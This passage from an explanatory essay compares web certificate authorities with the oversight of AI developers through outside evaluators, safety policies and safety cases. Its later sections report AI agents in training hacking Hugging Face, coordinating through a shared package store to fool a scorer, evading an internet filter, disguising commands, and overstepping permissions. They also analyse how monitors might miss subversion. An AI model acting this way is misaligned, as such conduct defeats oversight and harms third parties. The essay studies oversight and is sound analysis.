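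The case is still relevant to AI because the software changes constantly, most certifiers are private companies, and their customers usually pay them. (Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, charges nothing and relies on sponsors.) Website certification is also one of the few regimes in which certifiers actually lose their status.

### How an authority gets and loses its position

To get a certificate, a site's owner sends an authority the site's public key and proves control of the address, for example by placing a file the authority specifies on the site. The authority then signs the certificate. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the signature against its list of trusted authorities and shows a full-page warning if it finds no match. Removal from these lists therefore ends an authority's business, because site owners won't pay for certificates that trigger a warning and drive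 customers away.

*Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of authorities on a browser's list at about 600 in 2011. Any of them could issue a certificate for any website. A bank that chose a careful authority was still exposed to the most careless one, so site owners had little reason to pay more for a careful authority.

### DigiNotar's clean audits

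DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. In November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified its management system for three years, subject to yearly audits. This certification was in force on 17 June 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar's network.

The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach. Its first report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), describes outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the machines examined. The servers that issued certificates were in a physically secure room, but a single weak password gave access to all of them over the network. DigiNotar had also hired a security firm for regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. Those tests either missed the faults or did not lead to repairs.

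*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of what followed. The intruder issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. Nine days later DigiNotar's staff repaired a broken routine check, which then flagged certificates missing from the office records. The company revoked the ones it found and hired investigators, but didn't tell the browser makers. It also missed a forged certificate for Google's addresses.

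In August someone used that certificate to intercept connections to Google, almost all of them from Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues count 298,140 affected internet addresses, which only roughly indicates the number of people affected. An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack on 28 August by asking on a public forum about a browser warning. Chrome had shown the warning because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites.

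DigiNotar's system for cancelling certificates made the forgery harder to stop. A browser could check a certificate's validity with the company's server, but the server followed the usual convention and returned "good" for any serial number not in its records. The forged Google certificate was not in the records, so it passed. On 1 September DigiNotar began rejecting every certificate missing from its records.

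Investigators eventually identified 531 forged certificates and could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the records. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons for permanently removing the company from Firefox: it had kept the break-in secret, nobody knew how many forgeries existed, and attackers were already using them. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

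Comodo, a much larger authority, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011 and kept its status. Mozilla attributes this to Comodo containing the problem and reporting it immediately. ENISA points out that Comodo had roughly a quarter of the market and was arguably "too large to fail". Comodo's response and its size probably both mattered. It is sensible to be lenient towards authorities that report quickly, since otherwise they would have a strong reason to hide their mistakes, but this is hard to distinguish from leniency towards large authorities.

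### A public log of certificates

The forged Google certificate existed for seven weeks before an outsider noticed it. Google engineers designed a system called Certificate Transparency to shorten that time by making every new certificate public. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs, which Google, Cloudflare and other organisations run.
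2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, a commitment to add the entry within a set period, typically a day.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks for timestamps from at least two approved logs and blocks the site if they are missing.
5. Anyone can search the logs, and site owners can use software that alerts them whenever a certificate for their address appears.

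Chrome requires this for all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple's Safari followed later that year and Firefox in 2025.

The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without detection. This relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that changes completely if the file changes at all. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the top hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies only about log₂ n hashes. For a billion certificates, that is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so outsiders also need to compare the top hashes they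 receive.

Logging lets the people who can recognise a false certificate find it quickly, although it doesn't prevent one from being issued. Google knows which certificates it ordered, so it can spot one it didn't order. If logging had been required at the time, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the forged certificate or have browsers reject it.

The system fails if nobody checks the public logs of certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority that Microsoft trusted, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a popular service. The certificates appeared in the logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025, even though it sells alerts of this kind.

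### Symantec's slow removal

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, said its employees had made it as a test. Symantec first counted 23 such certificates. After Google found more, Symantec reported another 164 for other organisations' addresses and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Google warned Symantec and required it to log every new certificate from June 2016, almost two years before Chrome required this of all authorities.

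The logs then exposed more errors. In January 2017, it emerged that Symantec had issued certificates that the addresses' owners had not requested (Böck, 2017, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*). An independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, had found them. Symantec had let outside partners approve certificates without proper supervision. Google said that the number of doubtful certificates had grown from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec replied that only 127 were wrong and that they had harmed no one. The figures differ because Google was counting certificates whose checks it could no longer rely on.

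In March 2017, Google proposed that successive versions of Chrome lower the maximum age of the Symantec certificates they accepted, from 33 months in June to 21 months in September, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. After long public debate, Google settled on a slower plan. *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave Symantec time to hand over its certificate work to an independently run partner. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome first rejected certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it rejected those issued before June 2016, which Chromium calls the most at risk. Symantec did not have to log every certificate before that date, so outsiders had no complete record of them. Chrome rejected the rest in October 2018.

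Many site owners still weren't ready. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned them to replace their certificates two weeks before the April deadline. Mozilla postponed its own final step by about two months because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert.

### Entrust, removed without a break-in

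Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, lost its trusted status because of how it handled mistakes. In 2024 it found that more than 20,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to its policies. The fault was harmless to visitors, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. Entrust at first resisted revoking them and kept issuing faulty ones. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces the company's problems with Mozilla and other browser makers back to 2020.

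On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google requires an authority to offer users benefits that exceed the risk of trusting it. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. He may have been right about the certificates involved, but if an authority doesn't follow the procedure for a trivial fault, browser makers have little reason to expect it to do so in an emergency.

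Google had learned to do less damage to websites when it stopped trusting a certifier. Chrome rejected only Entrust certificates with log timestamps later than 11 November 2024, and older ones worked until they expired. Log operators issue the timestamps, so Entrust could not backdate certificates to avoid the cut-off, as the Chinese authority WoSign had done with an earlier rule. Companies could also keep trusting Entrust on their own computers. Apple's cut-off was 15 November and Mozilla's was 30 November, according to DigiCert. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in 2025.

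| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A concealed break-in and forged certificates | Unrequested certificates and poorly supervised partners | Years of rule-breaking and late revocations |
| How it came to light | A Gmail user's forum post | Searches of public logs | Public incident reports |
| Earlier public warning | None | Extra logging duty from 2016 | Repeated complaints from 2020 |
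| Time from announcement to effect | Days | About 19 months until Chrome rejected all old certificates | 4½ months until Chrome rejected new ones |

Browser makers removed Symantec, a major certificate authority, but slowly, because hundreds of thousands of sites needed time to switch. The removal disproved an earlier paper's conclusion, quoted in Schneier's *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption*, that browser makers could not revoke trust in major authorities at all, though the delay supports a weaker version of that claim. Even in DigiNotar's case, the Dutch tax administration kept using some DigiNotar certificates after November 2011, with extra precautions.

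### Revocation deadlines and the sites that break

According to DigiCert's (2024) discussion of Entrust, a certificate authority that finds a faulty certificate is supposed to explain what happened, revoke the certificate and help others avoid the mistake. Industry rules require revocation within 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as a stolen key, and within five days in most others.

Authorities often miss these deadlines. In 2020 Let's Encrypt found that a software error affected about three million certificates. It revoked more than half on time but left more than a million in use because revoking them would have broken many websites. In July 2024, a month after Google's decision on Entrust, DigiCert had to revoke about 83,000 certificates within a day because it had omitted an underscore from one of its checks. A customer that handles health-care payments obtained a court order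 to delay the revocation, and DigiCert gave some customers several more days.

Customers can reasonably complain when a missing character in a certificate threatens to take a hospital offline. But if certificate authorities may decide which faults are trivial, they will be tempted to excuse faults when replacing the certificates would annoy their biggest customers. Website owners can reduce this conflict by installing software that replaces certificates automatically.

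Even timely revocation is unreliable. ENISA found that browsers often skipped revocation checks or gave no clear warning when a check failed. Users also sometimes ignored clear warnings. When a New Zealand bank accidentally let its certificate expire, all but one of 300 users clicked past the warning. In the first section's formula, s was close to 1. Firefox gave users no way to bypass its block on DigiNotar certificates issued after 1 July 2011.

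### Rules that change by ballot

Certificate authorities and browser makers write their common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Members propose changes, discuss them and vote. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities voting and a majority of the browser makers. Each browser maker can also impose stricter rules on its own.

Browser makers have used that power to limit how long certificates last. In 2019 they wanted to cut the maximum lifetime to about a year, but most authorities voted against it. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days, and the authorities had to comply. In April 2025 the Forum approved a further cut proposed by Apple. The authorities voted 25 to none in favour, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted supported it.

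| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | How long an authority may reuse its check of who controls the address |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Short lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails. If a certificate becomes untrustworthy at a random time, it stays usable for half its lifetime on average, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the new one. Shorter lifetimes also require more frequent renewal. By the formula used earlier for revising standards, T = √(2C/h), an interval 8.5 times shorter makes sense if each renewal costs about 72 times less. Replacing manual renewal with software could plausibly save that much. The cost of an AI evaluation that takes experts several weeks is harder to reduce, so a 47-day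 limit would suit only its automated parts.

Audit standards also change, and the results no longer stay between auditor and client. A European standard for certificate authorities gained new requirements in February 2025, and in July an auditor found a problem with anti-malware software at the Dutch company KPN. *PKIoverheid* (2025), a public incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, describes the problem even though it affected no certificates. DigiNotar, which had belonged to the same government scheme, lacked antivirus software, but outsiders could not learn this from the clean audit certificate its auditors issued.

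### The power of a few browser makers

Chrome has roughly two-thirds of the browser market, so Google can end a certificate authority's business almost alone. Google also runs its own authority, so it judges its competitors. One reader commented on Mozilla's announcement about DigiNotar, complaining that the company was acting as judge, jury and executioner without a fair trial. A Mozilla employee replied that no authority has a right to a place in Firefox and that users who disagree can switch browsers. That reply would be less convincing from Google, because an authority that Chrome rejects cannot stay in business with only the users of other browsers.

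The European Union has limited browser makers' power to reject certificate authorities. A law adopted in 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that European governments supervise. Security researchers objected that it could force browsers to trust an authority they considered unsafe, and legislators added a right for browsers to take precautionary measures. Private companies shouldn't have unlimited power over other businesses, but governments also run or favour authorities, and their judgement can fail. In the DigiNotar case, the Dutch government first asked Mozilla to exempt its DigiNotar certificates from removal, then withdrew its assurance that they were safe.

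Browser makers have generally used their power to remove certificate authorities well, probably because they have better incentives than most certifiers. They don't depend on the authorities' fees, and a forged certificate harms their own users. They also discuss most cases in public, where anyone can see the evidence. An independent appeal would add some protection against biased decisions, as long as browsers didn't have to keep trusting a dangerous authority while its appeal was pending.

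### What a public log for AI could contain

Certificates are safe to publish, but some AI audit findings are not. A report may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards or which dangerous task it can help with. A public log could still record that an audit took place and fix its contents without revealing those details. An entry might contain:

- a hash identifying the exact version of the model and its safeguards
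- the evaluator, who accredited it and who paid
- the kinds of test, the access given and the hours of expert work
- the result, measured against a limit set in advance
- the validity conditions and the expiry date
- later incidents, corrections and withdrawals
- a hash of the full confidential report

The last item works like a sealed envelope. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the report from its hash, but a regulator who receives the report later can compute the hash again and see whether anyone has changed a word. (For a very short report, the evaluator would add random characters so that nobody could guess the text and test the guess.)

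Evaluators should open the log entry before testing begins. If a developer commissioned five audits, the log would show all five, including any it abandoned, and not only the final pass, as Manheim and colleagues feared. The log also needs an equivalent of the browser's refusal, such as cloud companies or large customers refusing to run a model without a valid entry. Otherwise developers could leave out the audits that went badly.

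Such a log would reveal missing, late or altered reports, but it would be much less useful for detecting careless tests. Google can immediately recognise a false certificate for its own address, but an outsider who reads "passed, 400 hours of testing" has no similar way to tell that the result is wrong. To check, someone would have to read the confidential reports and repeat a sample of the tests, as the second team did in Gujarat.

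Even a brief log entry can reveal too much. "Failed the biological weapons test" would show a thief which model is worth stealing, and Certificate Transparency has already exposed unannounced products through the web addresses that companies registered for them. An evaluator could first log only the hash of a sensitive entry, then publish the text after the developer had fixed the problem or withdrawn the model. Someone would have to set a deadline for publication, or developers could keep the worst results sealed indefinitely.

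## AI companies' own safety rules and the outside evaluators they hire

A public log of AI audits would be of little use if developers denied evaluators access or carried on after a bad result. In 2026 the leading American developers gave some evaluators access and sometimes stopped work, but mostly under rules they had written themselves and could change.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell short of what the policy required. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on roadmaps of planned safety work and on Risk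 Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. This is reasonable for one company in a close race, but if every company reasons this way, none will stop, because none has a significant lead. The argument therefore supports a joint slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for that September.

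The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could withdraw it at any time and nobody outside the company could have enforced it.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

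On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press links this pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the actions it had permission for, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

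Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably reduced their revenue, so their safety rules aren't just for show. Shelving a model is the best outcome that stop authority can achieve, because the model then has no customers. But the companies made each decision themselves, without a regulator's order and largely on evidence from their own systems. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI could judge. Outsiders also seldom hear about the stops that companies consider and reject, so this list can't show how reliably companies stop.

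A developer may also be slow to notice that it has a reason to stop. Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's centre for testing AI, points out that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). California sued OpenAI later, in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

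### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the attack. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under.

The agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked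 so that they could fool it.

OpenAI decided which dates the team could examine, and the agreed scope was seven questions. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned repairs. OpenAI had also deactivated the internal model most involved, so the investigators couldn't run new experiments on it. The team originally had two days. When it pointed out gaps in the data in its draft reports, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more data, which METR says greatly strengthened the work.

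OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from omissions the report points out.

Three investigators could not read some 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of credits for its models free of charge. The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by disguising some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

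People could check an AI reader with fairly little effort by reading a random sample of the transcripts it read and comparing their conclusions with the AI's. If they found no serious misreadings in 60 transcripts, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such errors below 5%, at 95% confidence.

According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a full investigation should trace the misbehaviour to its causes, such as particular training runs, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove them. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation gives the public a much better account of what the agents did than OpenAI's statements alone would, but the investigators had no mandate to judge whether the fixes would prevent another attack.

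### Pressure on evaluators who take no fee

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The free credits from OpenAI were worth less than 1% of that. Compared with the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by the factories they audited, METR should be in a strong position to report bad news.

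METR's staff nevertheless describe a different kind of dependence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (reported by CalMatters). METR's investigators at OpenAI wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

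Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her and describes one proposed remedy, which is to pay evaluators from a pool of company and government money. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The pool resembles the central fund in the Gujarat experiment and would help evaluators who charge fees. It would do little for METR, which doesn't charge fees but could still lose its access to companies.

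Evaluators would be freer to criticise a company that could not deny them future access. If it can, the company could still admit several evaluators at once. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for this, with each group given the same access as the company's own safety staff. Readers could then compare the evaluators' reports for signs that one had softened its findings.

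### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". When the two companies then negotiated terms, both at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026).

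Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

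OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which analyses the internal workings of models) as assessors. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. It draws on Reuters, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with further details from OpenAI and Apollo's public statements.

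| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
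| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings on risk | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about those limits | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

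Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Goodfire's work is the furthest from an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings.

The rules on talking to staff drew the sharpest criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von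 Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

Boeing's experience suggests that these limits matter. Some of its employees had concerns about MCAS that did not reach the FAA in time, and an outside evaluator would have learned more from talking to them than from reading the official hazard assessment. An AI company employee with similar concerns is less likely to share them if the evaluator has to tell the company first.

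OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and the confirmation process lets them use what they hear informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. A cautious start is understandable when outsiders will see some of a company's most valuable secrets. But Tomek Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and by the time he made this criticism, OpenAI had fired him and two other employees who worked on safety.

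### Anthropic's redacted speed-up

An earlier METR project at Anthropic, which the company treats as separate from the embedding, gives the best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve. For about 11 weeks ending in late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research would leave less time to develop safeguards for each new generation of models.

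Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's range of uncertainty was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating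 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The public wording was arithmetically defensible, but it was misleading as a summary because the measurements were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that ties precautions to a threshold should say in advance what it will do when the evidence doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. For example, it could treat the threshold as crossed once there is more than a one-in-five chance that it has been.

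METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could hardly have reached that conclusion.

However, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other developers go faster, increasing the danger that worries METR (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is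 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

His safety argument has some merit, but it also coincides with the commercial interests of Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A second evaluator could settle much of the doubt, without revealing anything to competitors, by examining the same unredacted evidence and publishing only whether it agreed with METR.

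METR could say publicly that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic decides whether it did and what to do about it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

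1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they could hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews both sets of reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

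Banks and other large companies have similar arrangements, which help because an outside auditor's bad news goes to directors who are not responsible for launching the product. OpenAI has part of such an arrangement. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access to that committee. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord.

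The accord leaves out most of what would make an audit reliable. It does not specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company sees the result. A company could therefore comply with all four layers and still choose a lenient evaluator. The accord also doesn't say what the board committee must do about a serious danger, so a committee could read an alarming report, ask for improvements and let the release go ahead. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though its text suggests that lawmakers might eventually make the steps law.

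Government evaluators would depend less on the companies' goodwill. Taylor says the federal programme he helped set up in 2023 needed teams inside the AI companies but had neither the money nor the access. He wants Congress to fund such teams and the government to publish some of its tests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund and that would test models they volunteer. Taylor objects that this would leave the measuring to the institutions being measured. Public funding would remove one source of pressure, but the FAA's managers sometimes sided with Boeing even though Boeing did not pay them.

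### How much an auditor takes on trust

AI companies' arrangements with outside evaluators differ so much that customers learn very little from the phrase "independently evaluated". Readers could use the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues define to see how much an auditor relied on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can cover | Status in January 2026 |
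|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions again | The full range of relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
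| 4 | Too little for a serious deception to succeed | The same, with serious deception by the company ruled out | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, the Hugging Face investigation looks like level 1, since OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data. METR's autumn work at Anthropic seems closer to level 2, because it drew on staff interviews and a private Risk Report and covered research across the company.

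Brundage and colleagues cite technical and organisational obstacles to reaching the top levels. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the company has disclosed every relevant model and training run, and that the records are genuine. At present, auditors mostly have to trust the company's list of training runs. Readings taken directly from the computers in a data centre might reveal an undisclosed run, but the auditor would have to trust the instruments and know about every data centre. The altered transcripts at OpenAI raise a further difficulty, because even an honest company can hand over records that its models have falsified.

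The paper's validity conditions address another weakness, that evidence goes out of date. METR's review of the Risk Report came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. A finding of low risk could carry the condition "the company is not using a more capable model than those examined". The finding would then lapse on the day the company began using such a model, even if the auditor had not finished a new review. Brundage and colleagues propose combining these conditions with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour, and periodic deep reviews of those that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews.

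To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that make it harder to seek out a lenient auditor. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees accountants of public companies. California has begun to consider licensing auditors.

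Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain influence if companies adopted the paper's advice. The proposal would make differences between audits visible, which is useful even if nobody reaches the top levels. It would also create a label that customers might misread. "Level 1" means that the auditor depended heavily on the company, but on a product page it could easily look like a top grade.

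### Arguments that a training run is safe

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed to require safety cases for frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The developer would have to show that the run is safe, so a lack of proof of danger wouldn't be enough. Because developers would make the argument before or during training, the requirement would also cover models that never go on sale, such as the internal model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

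Apollo's work at OpenAI provides an example of the kind of claims involved. Mowshowitz quotes the four that it will assess, all concerning "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not provoke it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

These claims support each other less than they seem to. The finding that models have not attempted subversion is only as reliable as the monitors meant to detect it. If a model made three attempts and the monitors had an independent 90% chance of catching each one, they would miss all three once in a thousand times. With a 20% chance, they would miss all three about half the time. Clean test results, in turn, are good evidence only if the model did not recognise the tests.

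The loss of a British military aircraft shows how a safety case can go wrong. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have exposed that danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They ended up doing paperwork to document a conclusion they already believed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left many hazards unresolved, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

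AI developers could make the same mistake. A team that has trained ten models without a disaster may assume the eleventh is safe and collect evidence to support that assumption. The team also has a strong incentive to complete the safety argument, since failing to do so would delay an expensive training run.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was badly done but the method is sound. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases kept but shortened and renamed "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. Defenders can also argue that a fixed list of tests soon becomes outdated, whereas a developer has to adapt a written argument to each new system and state its assumptions where critics can attack them. These are good reasons to prefer a safety case to a checklist, as long as someone with enough access and time is trying to prove the safety case wrong.

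OpenAI has allowed Transluce to read safety case documents during its pilot. But a safety case for a training run concerns a model that the company has not yet released, and Transluce may not publish its findings about internal-only models. If Transluce found a flaw in the safety case, it could tell OpenAI's board committee, which would have to decide whether to stop the run.

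## The first laws on AI audits and certification

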